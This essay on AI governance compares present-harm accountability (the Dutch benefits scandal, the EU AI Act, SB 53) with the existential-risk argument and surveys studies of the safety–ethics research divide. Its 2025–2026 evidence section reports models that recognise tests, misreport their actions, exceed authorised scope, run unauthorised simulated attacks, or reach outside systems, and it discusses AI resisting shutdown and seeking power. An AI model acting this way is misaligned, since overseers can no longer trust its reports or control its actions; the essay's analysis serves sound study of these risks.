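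The cases show how AI products fail but not how often, since journalists generally do not write about the ones that work. Raji and colleagues also concentrated on failures of the technology itself and set aside failures in a system's surroundings, so most of what happened to the Dutch parents would fall outside their four types of failure.

They are less convincing about loss of control, which they call an "extremely premature" concern. They argue that anyone who fears AI will work too well must first assume that it works. That is a fair reply to claims about the benefits software then in use, but a program can be unreliable at its assigned job and still be good at getting around restrictions. The paper appeared five months before ChatGPT, and lawmakers have since written rules about loss of control.

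### Four instruments of accountability

Before a system goes into use, its owner can carry out an impact assessment, which studies whom the system might harm and how. This catches problems while they are still easy to fix. An assessor who went through the Dutch model's indicators would probably have questioned the use of nationality. But an assessment covers only the harms that someone thinks of, and the organisation that wants the system usually carries it out. In 2013 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, warned parliament that the new fraud checks could affect honest citizens, but the example he gave was that they might have to wait longer for their money.

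In an audit, someone who did not build the system examines it before or after release. Auditors are good at finding differences between groups, as *Gender Shades* did for face analysis, but they may test too narrowly. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the "four-fifths rule" and rarely check whether the tool can identify good candidates. Under this rule of thumb, a tool that selects 50 of every 100 men should select at least 40 of every 100 women. A tool that picked candidates at random would normally meet this rule.

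Britain's Home Office began cancelling visas because of voice recognition results it had no expertise to check. The testing company ETS had used the technology to look for people who sat English exams on behalf of foreign students, and it classed 97% of the tests as suspicious. Experts later disagreed about whether the error rate was 1% or 30%. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won, but only a fraction of those won by disproving the accusation of cheating.

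Auditors also need access and honest answers. In 2017 the Dutch tax office told the data-protection authority that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Two years later, a division director at the tax office admitted that this was wrong or incomplete. An employee had also deleted old database searches by nationality, citing privacy rules, so investigators could not establish what staff had done with the results. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, complained that it had been "misled several times" (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020).

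Incident reporting after release can reveal a pattern of harm that no test predicted, if somebody collects the reports and looks for one. From 2013 onwards, Dutch ministers received letters and memos about parents facing enormous repayments. The parliamentary committee found that the ministers tended to treat each warning as a separate incident. Reporting also misses harm that people do not know about. An applicant who waited three months for her money could not have known that her nationality had raised her score.

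Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm, and a lawsuit can also force them to hand over evidence. Idaho called its formula a trade secret until a court ordered the state to disclose it. The plaintiffs then learned that the formula's developers had thrown out two-thirds of the records because of errors and data that made no sense. American regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can pursue a company for misleading claims about a product without proving that the company meant to deceive.

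But legal rules leave out many kinds of harm. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. The rules cover injury and damaged property but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so they would not have helped the Dutch parents. When some of those parents went to court, judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

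Fines have limits too, especially when the offender is part of the state. The tax office had also kept a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. DutchNews' *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021) reported that it held 270,000 names, including those of minors. The tax office was later fined €3.7 million (DutchNews, 2022). The fine was paid with public money and came to less than €14 for each person on the list.

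### Separate legal tracks for deployment harm and loss of control

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates some systems by what they are used for and others by how powerful they are. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers of systems for these uses must manage risks throughout each system's life, check the training data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Once the systems are in use, developers must monitor them and report serious incidents, which include breaches of fundamental rights as well as injuries. Public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights before first using such a system.

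The Dutch risk model would probably count as high-risk. Some systems on the list are exempt from the duties because they only do preparatory work for a human decision, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had already classified the tax office's model as profiling. The division would therefore have had to examine the model's indicators and give its staff a way to interpret the scores. It could have met all these duties and still reclaimed €10,000 over a €300 mistake, because the repayment rule is part of benefits law.

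A separate part of the act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this of any model that took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

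A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Discrimination is not on the list, though developers must consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks. Most large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

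California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers only the most powerful models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It came a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047 and relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

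SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must report some cases of a model deceiving them to get around their controls, even if nobody is harmed. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. California addresses discriminatory hiring software separately, in employment rules that took effect in October 2025.

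In Europe the rules for powerful models came into force well before most of those for high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, widened the gap:

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| EU bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| EU duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
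| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| New EU bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

A benefits office with a small scoring model therefore has until December 2027 to comply with duties designed for systems like the Dutch one, although it must already obey privacy and equality law. Both tracks can apply to the same product. If a company builds a hiring tool on a very large model, the model's developer is responsible for systemic risk and the company for how the tool treats applicants.

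The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February of that year, divides risks differently, by how harm comes about: malicious use, malfunctions, or AI's wider effects on society, which it calls systemic risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. An engineer might find that natural, but the laws keep the two apart. The report also uses "systemic risks" differently from the AI Act, to cover matters such as jobs and human autonomy rather than the capabilities of a particular model. The 2025 edition had a section on bias, but the 2026 edition, which concentrates on risks emerging at the frontier of AI, does not.

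### Turning a demand for justice into a requirement

Engineers often object that they cannot build "justice". They can test whether a model flags an application within two seconds, but "treat Dutch and foreign applicants fairly" has several meanings, some of which conflict.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 Dutch applicants make a mistake, and 200 of 1,000 foreign applicants do, perhaps because the form is hard to follow for people still learning the language. A model catches 80% of the mistakes in each group, and half of the applications it flags in each group contain one. It therefore flags 160 Dutch applicants, 80 of them wrongly, and 320 foreign applicants, 160 of them wrongly. This means it wrongly flags about 9% of the 900 Dutch applicants who made no mistake, but 20% of the 800 foreign applicants who made none. As long as one group makes more mistakes than the other, all three rates can be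 the same for both groups only if the model never flags anyone wrongly or catches no mistakes at all.

In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger reply that safety has never been purely technical. Car designers assumed that seatbelts and crash-test dummies based on an average man would protect everyone, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. During the pandemic, pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients. These complaints about unequal treatment lead directly to requirements to test cars with female dummies and oximeters on every skin tone.

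Engineers could write much of what the Dutch parents needed as requirements that a tester could check. The model must not use nationality, and the official must see why it selected an application. The division must reclaim only what it overpaid, and no one may label a parent as negligent without a second official's agreement. The objection has more force when people must choose between definitions of fairness, as with the three rates. Legislators and the people affected should make that choice, and engineers can then build systems that meet the chosen definition.

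### Absent victims and fast events

Governance instruments work best when there is a victim who can complain, a record of what happened and an institution that survives to respond. A future disaster, such as human extinction, provides none of these, so nobody can sue over it or report it as an incident. Impact assessments do look ahead, but assessors can defend a prediction more easily when something similar has already gone wrong. Vallor and Luger point out that many people are not safe from AI now. That is a good reason to help them first, but we can infer little from it about how likely a future disaster is.

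Institutions also respond slowly. The Dutch ombudsman reported on the benefits affair in 2017, four years after the crackdown began. The courts abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in 2019, and the first fine for the use of nationality data came in late 2021. NL Times' *Data privacy watch dog puts Dutch Tax Authority under increased supervision* (2024) reported that the tax office would spend five years under closer supervision after revelations about another database. In its annual report for 2023, the data-protection authority complained that "very little has changed" in how the government uses algorithms.

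The Dutch affair lasted for years, which gave journalists, lawyers and parents time to expose it. An AI agent with access to a bank's payment system could do damage in minutes, so even a 24-hour reporting deadline would be far too long. Regulators can require spending limits and automatic shut-offs in advance, but once the agent starts moving money, they have to rely on what engineers have already built.

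## The existential-risk framing and loss of control

People who take the existential-risk framing worry about disasters that nobody could repair afterwards. A bank's losses from a faulty AI agent are not of this kind, because the bank can switch the agent off, repay its customers and write new rules. *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper in which Bostrom defined the term, sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft harms an owner who will recover, while genocide can end a whole people. An existential risk threatens everyone with a disaster from which humanity would never recover.

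Under Bostrom's definition, a conventional world war is not an existential risk, because the survivors could rebuild. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical essay on Bostrom's paper, objects that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and puts some of the worst violence in history in a lesser category. Bostrom did write that an endurable disaster may still be horrible, but he also called the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", which understandably offended people.

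In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) later reworded the definition to cover the loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord shortened it to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under either wording, everyone alive could survive an existential catastrophe, for instance if AI systems ran the world badly and people could never regain control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) points out that Ord means a single decisive event, and argues that smaller harms could also add up to a collapse.

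Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. It can be brief, as when a bank loses control of a payment agent for ten minutes. The existential-risk framing concerns the possibility that people permanently lose control of much more powerful systems.

### The argument, premise by premise

The usual argument is that AI systems will become more capable and work for longer without supervision, and some will end up with goals that differ from what people want. More money, computers and influence would help a system reach almost any goal, and it couldn't pursue that goal if it were switched off, so these systems would gain from acquiring resources and avoiding correction. People would then fail to stop them in time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a detailed version of this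 argument. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks.

Whether AI will become capable enough is an empirical question. Carlsmith means systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Hacking is another such task, and OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "critical" in that area in September 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the rating means that with the right tools the model could find unknown weaknesses in secure systems and work out how to attack them without a person guiding each step. Evidence against the premise would include new models failing to improve for years despite heavy spending.

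Whether companies let AI work alone for long periods will depend partly on whether it is profitable. Carlsmith thinks they will have strong incentives to build systems that make long-term plans and understand how power would help them. He gives a 20% chance that companies won't have these incentives, mainly because collections of specialised programs might do the same jobs. His argument would be much weaker if most of the profit from AI came from narrow tools, with a person approving each step.

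Researchers have already built systems, mostly simple ones, whose goals came out wrong. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end and let it fall. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. If he is right, this premise fails for the most capable systems, where it matters most.

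The claim about resources and correction, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, mixes logic with prediction. It is a matter of logic that an AI travel agent cannot book flights, or pursue any other goal, after the customer has switched it off. That a real system would resist being switched off is a prediction, which experiments can test. It would count against the prediction if capable agents accepted correction even when this meant failing their task, in tests they did not recognise as tests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore lists as a further precondition that some systems will be aware that they are AI and know whether they are in training or in use.

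Whether people could stop such a system depends on how closely they watch it and how fast they act. On 20 September 2026 an experimental OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Nobody lost control for long, but that delay could be too long with a more dangerous model. Carlsmith also worries about systems that behave well for years after release because seizing power is not yet worth the risk. Monitoring that keeps catching misbehaviour when capable models are trying hard to hide it would be good evidence against this premise.

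The last step, that losing power permanently would be a catastrophe, is a value judgement that no experiment could settle. Some philosophers deny it, for example because they think our successors might be wiser than we are. Carlsmith accepts that people may one day rightly share power with AI, but he wants that to be a deliberate choice.

### Expected deaths without a known probability

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance, or one in 1,000, that AI kills everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

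$$0.001 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000{,}000.$$

If everybody dies in one of 1,000 imaginary worlds and nobody dies in the rest, the average is 8 million deaths per world. A policy that halved the risk would save 4 million lives in expectation, so on this reasoning it would be worth more than a health programme certain to save 1 million people.

Bostrom also counts people who have not been born. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be at least $10^{16}$ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would then be worth $10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^8$ lives, or 100 million. With this many lives at stake, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any precaution, and evidence about the probability hardly matters. Bostrom himself says that putting existential risk first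 is at best a rule of thumb.

The calculation with 8 billion people does depend on the evidence. At a probability of 10%, the expected deaths rise to 800 million, and at one in a million they fall to 8,000. Nobody can find the right probability by counting past cases. Natural disasters at least have a record, and engineers have a 3/n rule for estimating the highest likely failure rate after n test runs without a failure. If humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, the rule puts the risk of extinction from them below about 3/2,000, or 0.15% per century. Even that limit is unreliable, because nobody would be here to record an extinction. AI much cleverer than people has no record, so n is zero and the rule gives no limit.

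Bostrom admits that no rigorous statistical method can supply precise probabilities for such scenarios, but denies that this makes the risk negligible. Someone who can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, he argues, has good reason to stay out unless the benefits of going in outweigh the danger. He adds that when an expert puts a risk at one in a million, the chance that the expert has made a mistake may be far larger. This is a good argument against confident reassurance, but it applies equally to confident predictions of doom, and it doesn't help anyone choose between estimates of 0.1% and 10%.

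Carlsmith tried to reach a figure by estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplying:

| Claim about the years to 2070 | Probability if the claims above it are true | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can build and afford AI that plans, understands power and beats the best people at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
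| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The table makes it easy to see where someone disagrees. A reader who put the third claim at 10% instead of 40%, for example, would get about 1.3%. But every number is a personal judgement. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also worries that most people he discusses the subject with are already concerned about it. In May 2022, a year after publishing the report, he raised his estimate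 to more than 10%.

Other experts are just as far apart. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, gave 0.38%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

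These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they are not directly comparable. Forecasters who are good at predicting next year's elections may not be good at predicting events in 2100. Researchers who were worried about the risk may also have been more likely to answer the survey. The forecasts are still useful evidence that informed people take the risk seriously, but they cannot replace the missing frequency data, which the forecasters also lack.

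### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent evidence concerns whether AI systems recognise tests and stay within the limits people set. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for random guessing.

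Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) turned the measurement into a public tool, *EvalDetectBench*, which uses transcripts from the tests that companies now use to assess their most advanced models. It measures how well a model spots tests and how easy each test is to spot. Test designers can use the second measure to find which of their tests look artificial.

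Evaluation awareness could undo the reassurance engineers get from a clean test run. Suppose the travel agent passes 3,000 test bookings but recognises 90% of them as tests and is careful only then. Only the other 300 results are evidence of how it behaves with customers, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If it recognised every test, the results would give no bound. However, a model that can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked may not do so unprompted during a task, and a model that does notice a test may not change its behaviour.

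On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what it had done.

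Ordinary commercial demand may be part of the cause. Customers complain when a model gives up on hard tasks, and Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from acting without authorisation. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company plans to look for the root cause and to train later versions, built on the same base model, with rewards for correct behaviour.

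The decision shows that a developer found these problems serious enough to give up a launch. It doesn't show that the model wanted power, since a program trained to finish a job might overstep its limits simply to finish it. Outsiders also have little evidence to assess, because "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't give a failure rate and OpenAI chose both the tests and the bar.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs in simulated cybersecurity exercises, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The still older GPT-5.5 never did, though it took a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, on the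 grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so 29.2% is not the rate customers would see. It also noted that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. A model that thinks its actions have no real consequences has less reason to hold back, so in this case evaluation awareness could make a model look worse than it is. Even so, the model broke the instructions of the exercise, and newer models did so more often than older ones, which gives some reason to doubt that such behaviour will disappear as models improve.

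Anthropic publishes risk ratings for its own models. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, and rated the risk very low but not completely negligible. The company had found no consistent dangerous goals, and it doubted that the model could carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the rating. But the rating is not a numerical probability, so it can't be used to calculate expected deaths, and the argument that the model lacks the ability to carry out sabotage unnoticed will no longer hold once models become capable enough.

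### How much power would an AI seek?

Thorstad's main objection is that people who argue for existential risk from AI repeatedly prove a weaker claim than they need. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI may find power useful without seeking it, and may seek some power without trying to disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk depends on AI systems trying to disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that they would.

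In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support part of the case mathematically by considering the many possible ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Suppose an agent can reach one of three permanent outcomes, which are being switched off, state A and state B. There are six ways to give these outcomes the scores 1, 2 and 3. Being switched off gets the top score in two of the six, so in the other four the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result, that options that leave more possible futures available tend to be best under most ways of assigning rewards.

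Thorstad answers with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. It replaces the off state with, say, ten harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. Ten of the 12 possible outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the top-scoring outcome is there in ten cases out of 12. By Turner's method of counting, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay.

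If that is right, designers have an easy fix. If it seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being switched off, then counting outcomes was never a good guide to behaviour, which is what Thorstad suspects. A random shuffle of his values could make him prefer robbing an old lady to helping her across the road, but he does not think luck is all that keeps him from robbing her, and training an AI isn't a random shuffle either.

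This is a strong reply to the theorem. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models understand morality too well to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes identified an action as out of bounds and took it anyway, so a model's ability to give the right answer is weak evidence of what it will do.

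Thorstad could fairly answer that attacking simulated software is far from disempowering humanity, and that no experiment has shown a system seeking power on that scale. People worried about existential risk reply that only some systems need to do so. They also think he misplaces the burden of proof. He wants an argument as strong as the policies it supports, while Bostrom would not go ahead until someone had checked for danger. The recent tests support the claim that capable agents overstep limits in pursuit of a task, but both sides are extrapolating when they go beyond that.

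### Falsifiability and human power

Critics also complain that nothing could prove the argument wrong, because a model that misbehaves in a test confirms the danger and one that behaves well may be pretending. Some versions of the argument deserve this criticism. But good behaviour is some evidence of safety unless models can recognise tests perfectly, and in the 2025 study they were worse at it than people. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He also expects many smaller failures before any very damaging one, so decades of powerful agents without those smaller failures should lower his estimate. However, this kind of evidence arrives slowly, and governments have to decide on rules before they have it.

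Some critics think this framing neglects who holds power over AI, which is a separate objection from the charge that it distracts from present harms. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. If a dictator's AI obeyed every order, millions of people could lose their freedom without there being a problem of control in Carlsmith's sense. *Democratising Risk* asks how researchers can keep their own values out of risk analyses that affect people who don't share them, and how they can stop others from using talk of catastrophe to justify dangerous actions. The second concern has some basis, since Bostrom's 2002 paper says that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk, and a government could use that claim to defend a wide range of actions.

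Carlsmith would reply that he had to limit his subject somewhere, and that he does discuss competition between developers who vary in caution. Bostrom's definition also covers a permanent global tyranny. But Carlsmith's estimate covers only disobedient AI, so it is a poor basis for deciding who should control AI that does what it is told. For example, a ban on all but two or three trusted developers might make an AI's escape less likely while leaving those developers with enormous power.

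### Precautions before the first accident

Engineers have learned much of what they know about safety from accidents such as air crashes. Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because there would be no second attempt. He adds that our institutions grew out of experience with survivable disasters. He also argues that markets provide too little protection against a danger that threatens everyone, because no company can charge everyone in the world for the protection they receive.

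Carlsmith gives a further reason for acting early, which is that an AI system with goals that conflict with ours might try to spread and to defeat the people containing it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to do either. An AI system might also hide the cause of an accident from investigators, a problem that air-crash investigators don't usually face with wreckage.

Precautions against a catastrophe can come before any accident. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be impossible, but Bostrom counts it as the first existential risk that people created because nobody knew that for certain at the time. The physicists could work from established laws of nature, while AI researchers have no comparable theory that predicts what a trained model will do.

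Developers can learn from small failures. When tests show that a model oversteps its limits, they can change its training before anyone is hurt, much as aviation authorities study near misses. This makes the two approaches less opposed than they first appear. But it also makes precautions depend on tests that models do not recognise as tests, and on developers who act on the results. Engadget quotes OpenAI's admission that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

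Delaying a model's release also denies doctors and programmers its help, and Bostrom accepts that preventive action has moral and economic drawbacks. If regulators demanded proof that a system could never escape control, probably no developer could supply it, but waiting for proof of danger might mean acting too late. Someone has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough to release a model, and OpenAI made that decision for GPT-6.1 Astra.

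## How separate the research communities are

Gaps in each framing would matter less if people with different framings worked together. For example, an engineer who had never thought about what happens when someone loses a benefit could ask a colleague who had. Two studies that tried to measure how often such contact happens divide researchers into an AI safety camp and an AI ethics camp, and both conclude that the camps are far apart.

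### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, nine on machine learning or language processing in general and three on ethics or secure and trustworthy AI. They kept every paper that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Many of these papers were irrelevant, so they used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers on other subjects. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

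The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper that matched only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" or "jailbreaking", counted as pure safety. One that matched only ethics keywords, such as "racial bias" or "hate speech", counted as pure ethics, and a paper that matched both kinds counted as mixed. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors the same way, using the keywords from all of an author's papers.

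They then left out everyone with a single paper and drew a network linking people who have written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of the links join people from the same camp. If researchers in two camps of this size picked co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

However, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) have the mixed label. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

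Other percentages in the study suggest an explanation. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. Suppose there are 100 links between the camps. There must then be about 277 links within safety, because 277 is 73.5% of 377, and about 214 within ethics, because 214 is 68.2% of 314. The share of links that stay within a camp is

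$$\frac{277+214}{277+214+100}=\frac{491}{591}\approx 83.1\%.$$

This is exactly the reported figure, so the calculation can't have included mixed authors as a separate group. The same method reproduces the study's other overall percentages to within 0.1 percentage points. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each one to the nearer camp. If they dropped them, the 83.1% covers less than half of the network and excludes the people most likely to work with both sides. If they assigned them, someone whose keywords were 55% safety and 45% ethics counts as a safety researcher.

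Researchers can also be labelled mixed too easily. "Testing" and "explainability" are on the safety list, while "misinformation" and "transparency" are on the ethics list, so someone who tests a misinformation filter could match both without any contact with people who worry about extinction. People who write more papers also have more chances to use a word from each list, and the mixed share rises from 18.3% of all authors to 51% when single-paper authors are excluded. The 51% figure therefore probably overstates how many researchers work across the divide, and the 83.1% figure probably makes such work look rarer than it is.

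Roytburg and Miller also argue that the two camps are connected mainly through a few people. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, are on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. If some of them left the field, many of those chains would break.

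To check whether this was unusual, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random without changing the network. The best-connected 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. This suggests that a few prolific co-authors connect almost any two groups in this network, and that their connecting role has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

The share of pairs of researchers connected by at most five co-authorship links is better evidence of separation. It is 16.9% for pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The share is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers. The data look more like a fairly close-knit group of safety researchers with ethics researchers scattered around it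 than like two rival blocs.

### How often authors discuss the other field

Researchers can read and argue with people they never write papers with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, therefore examined the content of 3,555 papers. The ethics set contains every paper from two conferences founded in 2018, FAccT and the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. For the safety set, they started with the collection used for their earlier review of 383 papers and added work, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

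They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields. "Integration" is how far it brings the ideas of both into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
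| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The total is 19 short because the researchers could not get the full text of some papers. Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the rest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* as an example of confrontation, which argues that people who fear loss of control assume that AI works.

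To check the model, the researchers themselves scored the 172 papers it had at first placed in the three rare modes and 100 random papers it had called disengaged. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

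The researchers had seen the model's answers and could move towards them, so those higher values are not an independent check. The original values, which are modest, better show how well the model matches human judgement. The sample of disengaged papers was also small. Even if the model had been right about all 100, the 3/n rule would allow an error rate of up to 3%, or about 100 misplaced papers among the 3,373. That is more than the 59 in the bridging group, so the exact count of bridging papers is unreliable. But moving 100 papers out of the disengaged group would still leave more than 92% disengaged.

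It is less clear what disengagement tells us about the researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as "a deliberate refusal to engage" with the tensions between the fields, yet a paper gets the label for having two low scores. Someone who trains a network to recognise altered images, as Mądry and colleagues did, has little reason to mention welfare fraud or the people who study it. The resulting paper would score 1 on both scales whatever its authors thought of AI ethics, even if they had never heard of it.

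The researchers don't show that the two fields discuss each other unusually rarely, because they offer no comparison, such as how often privacy specialists discuss fairness. They did find that safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety (40% against 25%), though mostly in passing.

The papers show little sign of open hostility. Confrontational papers make up less than 1% of the total, with a higher share in ethics (1.48%) than in safety (0.34%). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record the position that each of the 163 papers in the rare modes took on particular risks and remedies. About 71% of these positions were endorsements and 1.4% were rejections. Nobody compared the model's coding with a human's, but the gap between endorsements and rejections is large. Quarrels may be fiercer on social media, which the study did not cover.

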